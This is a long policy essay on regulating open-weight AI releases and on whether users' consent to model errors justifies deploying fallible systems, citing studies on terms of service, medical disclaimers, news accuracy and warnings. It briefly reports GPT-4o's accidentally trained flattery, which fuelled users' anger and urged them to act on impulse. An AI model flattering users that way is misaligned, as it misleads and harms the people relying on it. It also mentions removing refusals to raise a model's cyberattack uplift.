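Webster thinks the Chinese government could stop a release by legal or other means, so it evidently considered the risks of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 acceptable. He doubts that fear of political dissent would change its mind, because officials already monitor the domestic internet closely and the strongest models need expensive machines. He finds cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for it to block releases. The government would then also have to give up benefits of open release, such as foreign users, investment and influence.

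The main duties attach to different stages in each regime:

| Regime | Training | Release | Continued operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic-risk models | Notify the Commission; protect the weights | Evaluate, attack in tests and document the model | Report serious incidents; keep reducing risk |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers: safety framework, including protection of unreleased weights | Publish a report on the model | Report critical incidents |
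| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers: safety protocols | Publish the protocols | Report incidents within 72 hours |
| US testing framework | None reported | Voluntary testing of leading closed models | None reported |
| China's 2023 rules | Use lawful training data | Complete required checks before offering some public services | Control content and protect users of public services |

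Open-weight developers can meet nearly everything in the first two columns. In the third column, they can report incidents they know about, but they can supervise content and reduce risk only on servers they run.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

No law in the table sets a level of capability above which developers should keep a model's weights private. Concordia AI and Z.ai address this in their voluntary framework of November 2026. Z.ai publishes some of the most capable open-weight models and employs three of the framework's eight contributors, so it helped write a standard that people might use to judge its own releases.

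The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* asks developers to consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and who will supervise it
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users to groups with as much money and expertise as a developer
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without its safeguards, especially the steps that would otherwise stop an attacker
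- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover

A release crosses the threshold when the first three create more risk than the fourth can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that repairs its software quickly and too dangerous in one that doesn't. This complicates open release because people everywhere can download the weights at once. If a developer judged resilience by the best-prepared countries, it would expose the others to a risk they can't absorb.

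Concordia AI and Z.ai give three reasons for setting lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. First, a closed model's filters and account checks can reduce the risk. Second, a closed model's provider can exclude some users, whereas published weights are available to every kind of user, and an expert can share an altered copy with people who couldn't have made it. Third, fine-tuning can bring out abilities that are hidden in the released version.

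Suppose a model may score no more than 70 points on a test of how much it helps with cyberattacks. A closed model scores 60 with its safeguards on, so it passes. An open-weight model also scores 60 as released, but reaches 78 after someone removes its refusals. If removal always added 18 points, the limit for the released version would have to be 52 to keep the modified version within 70.

A developer that tests an altered version directly, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, should not subtract those 18 points again, because its result already includes them. It may still need extra margin for the wider range of users and the lack of supervision. The framework cites evidence that the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size, so no fixed deduction would suit every model.

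Developers then place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Publish, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

The yellow zone differs most from its equivalent for closed models. A cloud provider could keep selling a yellow-zone model and manage the risk with filters and customer checks, but an open-weight developer can use those measures only until it publishes the weights. The framework cites GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of good practice, but this is Z.ai's favourable account of its own decision.

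Moving a published model into the red zone doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, so the framework's thresholds are useful mainly before release, when the developer knows least about how people will use the model.

The framework also bases the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that surpass them get the most scrutiny, while those well below them get a simplified evaluation, which saves effort on models that add little. But if closed models improve quickly, an open model of unchanged ability could move from the strictest category to the lightest within a year, even if hospitals are no better defended. The framework's recommendation that developers review the cumulative effect of successive releases partly addresses this problem.

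The framework sets no numerical limits and relies on an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each of the four dimensions, so two developers could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model. It leaves loss of control off its list of risks that open release increases, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. DeepSeek's December policy does include loss of control in its pre-release tests.

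### Regulation by capability

Amodei proposes compulsory tests that would depend on a model's capability, regardless of how it is released. Özcan and colleagues similarly want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety. One advantage of such a rule is that it would exempt small, harmless open-weight models from duties that dangerous closed models would have to meet.

Opponents object that the same duties burden open-weight developers more than closed ones. The Mint article says California's SB 1047 would have required open-source developers to monitor and control what others did with their models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Its final text was milder than the article suggests, because the shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. But developers would also have had to take reasonable care that modified versions didn't cause critical harm, which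 is much harder for those who have published the weights.

How unfair this is depends on whether a law sets a limit on harm or prescribes a particular way of preventing it. Suppose one law caps a model's expected harm at 10 units a year, and another requires its developer to be able to switch off every copy:

| Model | Expected harm | Limit of 10 | Switch-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed; would cause 100, but safeguards prevent 95% | 5 | Passes | Passes |
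| The same model with open weights and no lasting safeguards | 100 | Fails | Fails |
| Open-weight, trained on filtered data | 8 | Passes | Fails |
| Small open-weight model | 1 | Passes | Fails |

The limit on harm treats the first two models differently because one is more dangerous. The switch-off rule also prohibits the last two, although both stay under the limit. The rule would in effect ban open weights, and Congress is already discussing compulsory "kill switches". A law could avoid such a ban by requiring an off switch only for copies that the developer runs, or only for models above a high threshold of danger.

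Nobody can measure expected harm this precisely, so a regulator has to use test scores, and a closed provider may overstate how much harm its safeguards prevent. The rule would be fair only if independent testers attacked those safeguards as hard as they attacked the open weights. It would also have to account for the risk that someone steals a closed model's weights.

The EU and California use computing power because it is easier to measure than capability, but it is a poor substitute. A developer that distils a stronger model can reach a given level of capability with less computing power, so its model might stay below the threshold while a larger, weaker one exceeds it. Lawmakers could use computing power to decide which models need a first check, then base the stricter duties on the results.

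Testing also costs small developers a larger share of their revenue, whether their models are open or closed. A $2 million evaluation is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 10% for one that takes in $20 million. Governments could pay for the tests or exempt weaker models, as Amodei suggests doing for those from start-ups and universities. Exempting all open weights would be a poor remedy, because it would also exempt dangerous models from large companies.

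A limit on harm also doesn't account for what users lose when a developer withholds the weights. A hospital that can't send records abroad may be unable to use the closed version. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a bargain that takes some account of this loss. Leading developers would gain protection from competition law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly publish capable models, each of which would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. This would give companies a reason to build models that could pass.

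But national rules have limited reach. If American law made a developer withhold a model while a Chinese company published an equivalent one, American users would lose a domestic option, and attackers could use the Chinese one instead. Hedlin argues that the United States and China could agree on standards more easily if both published leading open-weight models, because their commitments would then be comparable. Until they agree, each government can regulate the companies within its territory, including hosts that sell access to foreign models. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at certain chokepoints.

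## The argument that users accept the risk of errors

The laws on advanced models deal mainly with large-scale harm, so a wrong dose or a false sentence in a letter will rarely trigger the duties they impose. Developers try to make such everyday mistakes rarer, and they warn users about the rest. The warning supports an argument with three premises:

1. Users know that the model makes mistakes.
2. They choose freely to use it.
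3. The harm from its mistakes falls on them.

According to this argument, if all three are true, offering the model does not wrong anyone. That conclusion also depends on the premise that people cannot complain about a harm if they knowingly and freely accepted the risk of it.

### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone states the whole argument, but companies use parts of it. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual users outside Europe accept that any use of the output is "at your sole risk". They agree that they must check it before using or sharing it, and that it does not replace professional advice. They also "understand and agree" that it may not always be accurate. In the accuracy clause of its March 2023 terms, OpenAI (2023) told users only that they "should" evaluate the output.

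Google uses similar wording for NotebookLM, its research assistant. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Privacy Policy (ROW)* quotes terms in which Google calls the AI features experimental and tells people not to rely on them for medical or legal purposes. Companies write such clauses partly to limit their liability, which is a separate question from whether they have wronged anyone.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come closer to a moral defence, although on another subject. In October 2025 he announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults, to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). He said he wanted to give people a lot of freedom in how they use AI, "without being paternalistic" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He added that OpenAI would still not allow content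 that harms others, and that it would respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis.

Those limits exclude third parties and users who are in no state to decide, the people to whom the argument from accepted risk applies least well. Errors also differ from the erotica a user requests, because nobody asks for a wrong answer.

### The case for letting adults decide

The argument is strongest when it starts from personal freedom. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, writers on medical ethics often add that people are usually the best judges of their own good and care about it more than their doctors do. Adults climb mountains and ride motorcycles because they value the benefits more than they fear the danger. On this view, they are also entitled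 to decide that a quick and usually correct answer is worth an occasional wrong one.

Withholding a useful tool can also do harm. Suppose 1,000 people have an urgent question about a dose and can't reach a pharmacist. If they guess, 100 of them take too much. If they ask a model, 40 do, because it corrects 70 of the bad guesses and misleads 10 people who would have guessed correctly. A developer that withholds the model to protect those 10 leaves 70 others to take a dangerous dose. Nobody can tell beforehand which group they will be in, but each person faces a 10% risk without the model and a 4% risk with it, so anyone who knows these figures has a good reason to use it.

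The example compares the model only with having no model. If another month of work would have cut the 40 to 20, the developer also has to explain why it didn't wait. Its users' consent doesn't justify releasing the model early, just as a patient's acceptance of some risk of infection doesn't excuse a surgeon from washing his hands.

Such care becomes more important as the number of users grows. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each ran a one-in-a-million risk of serious harm every week, each could sensibly ignore it, but OpenAI would expect about 500 cases a week and could prevent many of them with a small improvement.

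### What users would need to know

Medical ethics has the most detailed account of what accepting a risk involves. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) lists seven elements. The person must be competent to decide and must act voluntarily. She must receive the important information and a recommendation, and understand both. Then she must decide in favour of the plan and authorise it.

Beauchamp and Faden distinguish two meanings of informed consent. In one, a person intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and without others controlling her decision. In the other, she merely satisfies an institution's rules, for instance by signing a form. Someone who clicks "I agree" without reading has consented only in the institutional sense. After researchers published an experiment on Facebook's News Feed, people disputed whether users had given informed consent by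 agreeing to the terms of service, according to *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*.

A developer is also mistaken if it counts its own warning as the user's acceptance, because telling people about a risk is different from getting their consent to it. Even doctors have confused the two. In a 1982 survey of American physicians, only 26% mentioned the patient's permission or agreement when they explained informed consent. Most seem to have thought it meant telling the patient about her condition and the proposed treatment.

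The usual warning also contains too little information. Beauchamp and Faden think people need to understand the material risks, meaning those a reasonable person has to know about to choose among the alternatives. "The model can make mistakes" omits how often the model is wrong about a user's kind of question and how serious the mistakes are. The warning is equally true of a model that gets one dose question in 50 wrong and a model that gets one in 5,000 wrong. A user who asks one dose question a week has about a 65% chance of at least one wrong answer in a year with the first model (1 − 0.98^52) and about a 1% chance with the second.

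The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for how much a doctor must disclose. Under the professional standard, doctors disclose what their colleagues usually do, so a developer could comply by copying its competitors' warning. Under the reasonable-person standard, the developer would have to give the facts most users would find relevant, such as error rates for common tasks. Under the individual standard, it would have to tell the woman who takes a blood thinner how well the model answers questions about that drug. A cloud developer could at least attempt this, because it receives her question before the model answers.

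Developers can't disclose errors they haven't discovered. Medical ethicists generally accept that patients can consent to a new treatment before research has revealed all its side effects. But van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that doctors usually know at least the possible effects, whereas the information a rational person would need about a new technology sometimes does not exist. Whether it exists for a language model depends on the error. Wrong doses are a familiar problem, and developers can measure how often they occur. Van de Poel's concern applies better to the flattery that OpenAI accidentally trained into GPT-4o in 2025, because the company had no test for it and could hardly have warned anyone.

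That episode also shows that users consent only to the risk they think they are accepting. Users who accepted that a model sometimes gets facts wrong had not thereby agreed to use one that fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Philosophers disagree about how much the user must understand. The paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that a person must understand what she is authorising. Others think a clear explanation and a fair opportunity to understand it are enough, since a doctor is not to blame if a patient refuses to listen. Even on this view, a developer must give users a real opportunity to understand the risk, and a vague sentence below the text box hardly provides one. Finding out how many users understand the risk requires surveys and experiments.

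A developer may object that it sells software, so the consent standards for surgery shouldn't apply to it. In most commercial transactions, the law doesn't require a seller to disclose everything relevant or check that the buyer has understood it. The objection is fair for many uses of a chatbot. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the need for strict consent grows with the risk and importance of the decision. A question about a dangerous dose is a medical matter even when a software company's chatbot answers it.

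### Whether users choose freely

Most adults can stop using a chatbot whenever they like, which suggests that they use it by choice. This is harder to judge when someone has no good alternative, such as a woman who asks a model about her symptoms because she can't afford a doctor.

Medical ethicists have a similar dispute about poor people who join a risky drug trial because it is their only way to get treatment. Some say that without a decent alternative, their consent is not voluntary. Yet a rich patient whose only hope is a very unpleasant drug has no decent alternative either, and doctors do nothing wrong by giving it to her if she consents. One solution is to ask whether the offer itself unfairly took away other options. By this test, the woman with the symptoms chooses freely, because the developer gave her an option she didn't have before.

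The argument is weaker if the model replaces something better. If a health insurer closes its nurses' telephone line and sends callers to a chatbot, those who use it have not shown that they are willing to accept its errors. An employee who will lose her job unless she uses a model is under still more pressure. People who don't know that a model wrote an answer have made no choice about its risks.

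The appeal to adult freedom also doesn't cover minors. OpenAI lets them use ChatGPT from the age of 13, or a higher minimum age in some countries, with a parent or guardian's permission. That permission may be a good reason to let a 14-year-old use a chatbot, but the parent is making a decision about the child's life rather than their own.

### A letter, a dose and a job application

The premise that harm falls on the user is true of some uses and false of others:

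| Use | Who accepts the risk | Can they check the output? | Who bears most of the harm | What consent can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | The writer | Usually | The writer | Nearly everything except harm to people mentioned in the letter |
| Asking about a dose | The patient | Seldom, without expert help | The patient | Harm to herself, if she has a fair idea of the risk |
| Screening applicants | The employer | Yes, but it has little reason to | Rejected applicants | Almost nothing |

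Suppose a tenant has a chatbot write to his landlord about a leaking roof. He knows the facts and can read the draft before sending it. If he overlooks a wrong date, he'll probably suffer no more than embarrassment or a delay, so a short warning is enough. But if the draft falsely blames a neighbour for the leak and he sends it, the neighbour may suffer too. The tenant deserves much of the blame for not checking, but his acceptance of the risk gives the neighbour no reason to put up with the accusation.

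The woman who takes a blood thinner would bear most of the harm from a wrong dose herself. Her family would suffer too, but so would a mountaineer's family if he fell, and people seldom conclude that he has no right to climb. The main difficulty is that she can't check the answer. OpenAI requires her to evaluate it for accuracy, but she asked because she didn't know the safe dose.

OpenAI also tells users not to treat the output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. This fits poorly with the argument from accepted risk, in which the woman and the company both understand that she will rely on a fallible model. A company that tells people not to rely on its medical answers but keeps providing them is like a beach owner who puts up a warning sign and then invites people into the water. A defender could compare the woman to a swimmer who accepts the danger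 by going past the sign, but that comparison would be better if the chatbot declined to answer.

In the third case, an employer uses a model to sort 400 applications for one job. Forty applicants are well qualified, and the model wrongly rejects four of them. The employer still has 36 good candidates, so the errors do it almost no harm. Each of the four wrongly rejected applicants loses a chance at the job and may never find out why.

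Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, a business customer is solely responsible for how it uses the output and for checking its accuracy. An employer that uses the output to assess job applicants has accepted these terms without the applicants' agreement. It also has little reason to look for errors, because they harm other people. In its terms for individual users, OpenAI forbids using output about a person to make important decisions about them, such as employment or medical decisions. The company therefore recognises that a user's agreement doesn't protect the people the output describes.

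An employer could ask applicants to tick a box accepting automated screening. If they have no other way to apply, ticking it shows only that they want the job. If many employers use the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be rejected by all of them.

Human recruiters make mistakes too. If they would have wrongly rejected eight qualified applicants where the model rejected four, the model is probably an improvement. But the justification for using it would then be its greater accuracy, which the employer would have to demonstrate, and not the employer's willingness to tolerate errors.

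### Why individual consent fits shared risks poorly

One response is to ask everyone who might be affected for their consent. In 1983 the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described new technology as an experiment on society and proposed informed consent as the test of whether it was acceptable. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) explains that doctors had first adopted the principle to protect patients' autonomy.

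Van de Poel gives several reasons why informed consent doesn't transfer well from medicine to technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if a developer could, each person would have a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain. In a medical trial, a person who refuses can stay out. But if one resident refuses to accept the risk of an explosion at a planned chemical plant, the company can respect her refusal only by not building the plant.

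Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group with similar interests could consent on behalf of the others. Van de Poel points out that they leave it unclear whether the group has to be unanimous. If it does, a single member can again veto the risk. If a majority is enough, some people will face a risk they rejected, and it is doubtful whether this still counts as informed consent.

Consent also comes after the system has been designed. Applicants who can only accept or refuse a screening system have had no say in what it measures or whether they can appeal. They might gain more from helping to decide these things than from a right to refuse the system.

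Van de Poel keeps the idea of a social experiment but replaces individual consent with a broader set of 16 conditions. Developers should inform the people affected, and a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. The people affected should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw. Since a majority could still sacrifice a minority, he adds that vulnerable people need extra protection, hazards and benefits should be distributed fairly, and victims should be compensated for irreversible harm.

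Other conditions concern how a technology enters society. Those responsible should expand its use gradually, monitor the results and be able to stop. A cloud developer can do all this, though OpenAI rolled out the flattering GPT-4o in only two days. A developer that publishes weights can proceed gradually until the release, but it can't stop the experiment afterwards.

Van de Poel thinks strong moral reasons can override any of his conditions, so the inability to recall weights doesn't rule out open release. But the developer needs better evidence before release, or benefits large enough to justify a step it can't reverse.

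### What justifies cars and medicines

Defenders of the argument can reply that society permits many risks without everyone's consent. Nobody asks pedestrians for permission before selling a car, and pharmacies sell medicines that harm some patients. If these risks are acceptable, it seems unfair to demand the consent of everyone a language model might affect.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson agrees that such a demand would be unworkable. If everyone could block every risk that others impose on them, he writes, the result would be "a society of stalemates". But in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he starts from people's right not to be exposed to danger by others, including drivers and companies, and asks what could override it.

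One possible rule is that the total benefits must exceed the total risks. Hansson rejects this because it would allow a factory to endanger its neighbours as long as the rest of the country gained enough. Another rule would allow a risk only if each exposed person gained more from it than she risked. That would end car traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing when a particular stranger drives past, although she does gain from living in a society where she and everyone else may drive.

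Hansson therefore looks at the whole system of risks and benefits that people exchange. Someone may live near a factory whose products she never uses, while using products from a factory that endangers somebody else. Such a system can benefit both people, but it can also be unfair, for example if one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system that works to her advantage. He calls this proposal preliminary, and it leaves open how to measure a fair share.

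Cars can meet this standard reasonably well. Nearly everyone benefits from road transport. Drivers need a licence, insurance and a roadworthy vehicle, and accident victims can claim compensation. Governments change traffic rules without each citizen's consent, but citizens can vote for a different government.

Medicines involve more individual consent, because the patient who takes the risk also hopes to benefit. Even so, a company can't normally sell an untested drug to anyone who signs a consent form. It has to run trials and convince a regulator, and it can recall the drug if doctors later report serious harm. The examples of cars and medicines therefore support offering fallible models under similar rules, but they don't show that users' acceptance makes such rules unnecessary.

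A defender of the argument would do better to compare models to medical handbooks, which publishers can sell without a regulator's approval even though they contain mistakes. But all readers of a handbook see the same page, so an expert who finds an error can warn everyone. A model may give each user a different answer in private, and other people might never see the wrong one.

### Why accepting errors does not permit misuse

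A fraudster who asks for a convincing bank letter and gets one has not been harmed by an error, and neither has the poisoner who gets a correct answer. The fraudster's victim has not accepted any risk, and he can't accept it for her, because people can consent only to what others do to them.

OpenAI's terms of use treat error and misuse separately. Users accept the risk of inaccurate output, but they may not use the services for illegal, harmful or abusive purposes. Progress on one problem can make the other worse. A more accurate model exposes honest users to less risk, but it would also have saved the hackers who used Claude in 2025 the time they lost on false passwords.

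A defender of open weights could argue that society gains enough from them to justify some misuse. This may be true of many models, but it is a different argument from saying that users accept the risk of errors. By Hansson's standard, its defenders would have to show that potential victims of fraud or cyberattacks also get a fair share of the benefits. That depends on how much risk a release adds and who gains from it, not on whether the people who download the model know that it is sometimes wrong.

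### Cloud users and people who download weights

Cloud users have to accept the model largely as the developer offers it. OpenAI forbids them to modify it, reverse-engineer it or bypass its safeguards. Their test results apply only until the developer changes the model, and if they disagree with a change to the terms, they have to stop using the service.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can make a better-informed decision about whether to accept its errors. A clinic can test its own copy, fine-tune it where it does badly, and keep using the version that passed. If its staff then accept the remaining errors, they come much closer to informed consent than someone who clicks through a cloud provider's terms.

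Few people who download a model are likely to be so thorough. Someone who picks an altered copy because it is popular may know less about its faults than a ChatGPT user does, especially if the uploader left out the original documentation. He also takes over tasks that a cloud provider would do, such as filtering dangerous answers and watching for corrections, and probably nobody else will do them if he doesn't.

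He can accept the resulting risk for himself, but not for his customers. If the clinic lets patients ask its model questions, they haven't agreed to that risk by coming in for an appointment. A company that builds an app on a closed model can't accept the risk for its users either, although the model's developer can still correct errors the company misses.

Contracts can move responsibility through several companies without anyone consulting the patient. Open-source licences normally exclude any warranty. ConductAtlas quotes terms in which Replicate, a company that hosts models, says it neither controls the models in its marketplace nor accepts liability for them. The maker of a health app may knowingly accept these conditions when it rents a model there, while the app's users don't know which model is answering them. They could consent only if the maker told them.

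### When consent would carry weight

A useful warning would describe the task and the alternatives. The health app might tell the woman that the model got ten of 500 test questions about doses wrong, that two of those answers were dangerous, and that she can call a pharmacist until midnight. She could then decide whether a quick answer was worth the risk. Because the possible harm is serious, the app should also check that she has understood. The tenant who wants a letter to his landlord doesn't need any of this and would rightly find it annoying.

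She would also have to be capable of deciding and have a real opportunity to refuse. If her insurer has closed the pharmacist's line, she can do little to avoid the risk even after being warned. The developer must have taken reasonable care to reduce errors. It must also tell users about changes that affect the risk, because their consent to the old model doesn't automatically cover the new one.

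Even then, her consent would cover only harm to herself. When an error could harm someone else, the user should ask for that person's consent if possible. A doctor who wants a model to summarise a consultation can ask the patient in the room, and write the notes herself if the patient refuses.

An employer with 400 applicants can't let each of them veto its methods, but it can tell them that it uses a model, measure how often the model rejects qualified people, and have a person reconsider any rejection on request. An employer that does these things has a better justification for using a fallible model than one that only asks applicants to tick a consent box.

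## Whether users know the risk they accept

The argument from accepted risk depends on users knowing that the model makes mistakes. Most of them probably know this. But the woman who takes a blood thinner also needs some idea of how likely a particular answer is to be wrong, and how badly. Researchers have tested how much of this people learn from terms of service, warnings and the answers themselves.

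### What people read before they agree

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Reading its terms of service at normal speed would have taken 15 to 17 minutes. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and took each user's first-born child as payment. Almost all participants (98%) missed these clauses. Those who refused the terms spent 90 seconds longer reading them than those who agreed.

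According to Sovern, writing on a consumer law blog, the participants were undergraduates in a communications class, so they may have been less careful than most people. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over, the results were much the same. YFile, the news site of York University in Canada, reports that 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* reports that 83% accepted terms that obliged them to give up a kidney or an eyeball.

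The participants in these experiments weren't signing up for a chatbot, and some people may read terms more carefully when a real company asks for real data. Even so, clicking "I agree" is very weak evidence that a user knows anything in the terms, including what they say about accuracy. Users may still know about errors, because they can learn about them from a notice in the app, a warning in the answer or their own experience.

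### Disclaimers in medical answers

In early 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 medical questions, three times each, to language models released between 2022 and 2025 (*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, 2025). They counted the answers that contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not qualified to give medical advice.

| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
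|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Models from the same year also varied widely. Among those from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. But two of the four models from 2025 never included one, and the other two did so in about 2% of answers.

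The woman who asked about the painkiller would hardly have noticed the change. On questions about medication safety and drug interactions, even GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to only 0.3% of its answers, compared with 80.7% on mental health. The models from 2023 and 2025 never added one to answers about medication.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor as a warning, although it might help users more than a statement that the model is not a doctor. They also sent their questions through the developers' APIs, so they did not measure the standing notices that apps display around the answers. Their results do not show whether app users see fewer warnings overall. If users now rely on the standing notice alone, its wording matters more.

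### What "can make mistakes" leaves out

ChatGPT has displayed the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice doesn't include an error rate, and users would need an explanation to understand one.

Suppose a model gets 1% of answers wrong and a user reads 20 answers a day. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one wrong answer in a day is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 18%

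Few people would guess this from the figure of 1%, and the result changes quickly with the error rate:

| Errors per answer | Chance of at least one error in a day | In a week | Expected errors in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 13% | 7 |
| 1% | 18% | 76% | 73 |
| 5% | 64% | Over 99% | 365 |

A model's errors are correlated. If it gets a drug wrong once, it will probably do so again, so patients who take that drug may get several wrong answers while most users get none. An average error rate would then understate the risk for those patients and overstate it for most users.

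The number of errors also does not measure how serious they are. Of the 73 errors in a year, 72 might be wrong dates and clumsy translations, and one might be a dangerous dose. A second model could make half as many errors and still be worse for this user if five of them were dangerous doses. The notice does not include the information she would need to compare the two models.

Its advice to check important information leaves her with most of the work. If checking an answer takes two minutes, checking all 20 takes 40 minutes a day. At an error rate of 1%, she would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes for each error she found. Many people would reasonably give up. If the app marked the 10% of answers most likely to be wrong, and these contained half of the errors, checking only those would take four minutes a day, or 40 minutes for each error found, though she would miss the other half.

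### How often assistants got the news wrong

An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* with the BBC. For the study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news.

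| What counts as a mistake | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A major problem of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information | 20% |
| A serious problem with sources, such as a missing or wrong attribution | 31% |
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |

The 45% figure in the EBU and BBC report attracted the most attention, but it includes problems other than false answers. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports major accuracy problems in 20% of answers, a figure closer to what most people mean by wrong answers. Sourcing problems also matter because a reader who wants to check an answer usually begins with the source it cites, and in nearly a third of cases that source was missing, misleading or wrong.

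Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share of any of the other three assistants. Users could not learn of this difference from a general warning that would apply equally to all four.

Public broadcasters have a stake in how AI assistants are judged because they compete with them for readers, and the EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information and media. The EBU's study also tested only news, which is harder for a model than a settled subject because it changes daily. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the share of answers to questions about BBC news that had significant problems fell from 51% in a study published in February 2025 to 37% in the EBU's. Developers have since released many new models, so a user in late 2026 would need a newer measurement, and one that covers her own kind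 of question.

### Whether warnings change what people do

A vague warning could still be useful if it made people more careful. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* describes a randomised trial of ChatGPT's own notice with 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses and then received advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other one. Half of them saw the notice displayed prominently with the advice.

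The warning made no significant difference to how readily the students took the advice. Because the researchers had written the cases to fit both diagnoses, a student who switched diagnosis was not necessarily making a mistake. The trial therefore measured whether the warning made students more cautious, not whether it helped them recognise bad advice.

To test that, researchers need questions with right answers and a measure that separates good judgement from general distrust. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used this one:

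appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

Suppose a man follows 80% of a model's good advice and 60% of its bad advice, a ratio of 1.33. A warning then makes him a quarter less likely to follow either, so he follows 60% of the good advice and 45% of the bad. He acts on fewer errors, but he also ignores more correct answers. The ratio is still 1.33, so the warning has not made him better at telling good advice from bad.

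Bo and colleagues gave 400 people in the United States two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers deliberately included bad advice, and half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. Some participants saw the plain advice, while for others the researchers added a reminder to verify it, highlighted the words the model was least certain about, or removed the final answer so that participants had to work it out from the argument.

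Only the reminder improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. The other two changes mostly made people rely less on the model, whether it was right or wrong. Participants got 36% of the logic questions right on their own and 46% with the model's advice. They would have got 62% if they had followed the model exactly when it was right and they were wrong. In some conditions, they gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after deciding correctly.

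This is the best evidence that a simple reminder can help. But the participants saw the reminder only a few times, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day will have seen its notice thousands of times. The researchers expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

A warning may even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a school student's exploratory study of 52 participants, found that some took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. Moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold did not significantly change how much participants thought it had influenced them. That measure is not very reliable, because participants who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.2 to 3.4 for those who had seen one.

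*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people use AI answers that may be wrong. It concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested, although they are among the easiest for a company to add. In one of the studies, one measure made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less likely to believe a particular false answer.

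### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People could manage without a good warning if they could recognise doubtful answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 301 people in the United States, who each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

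Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one 59 to 60% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information about the models' errors that their explanations did not convey.

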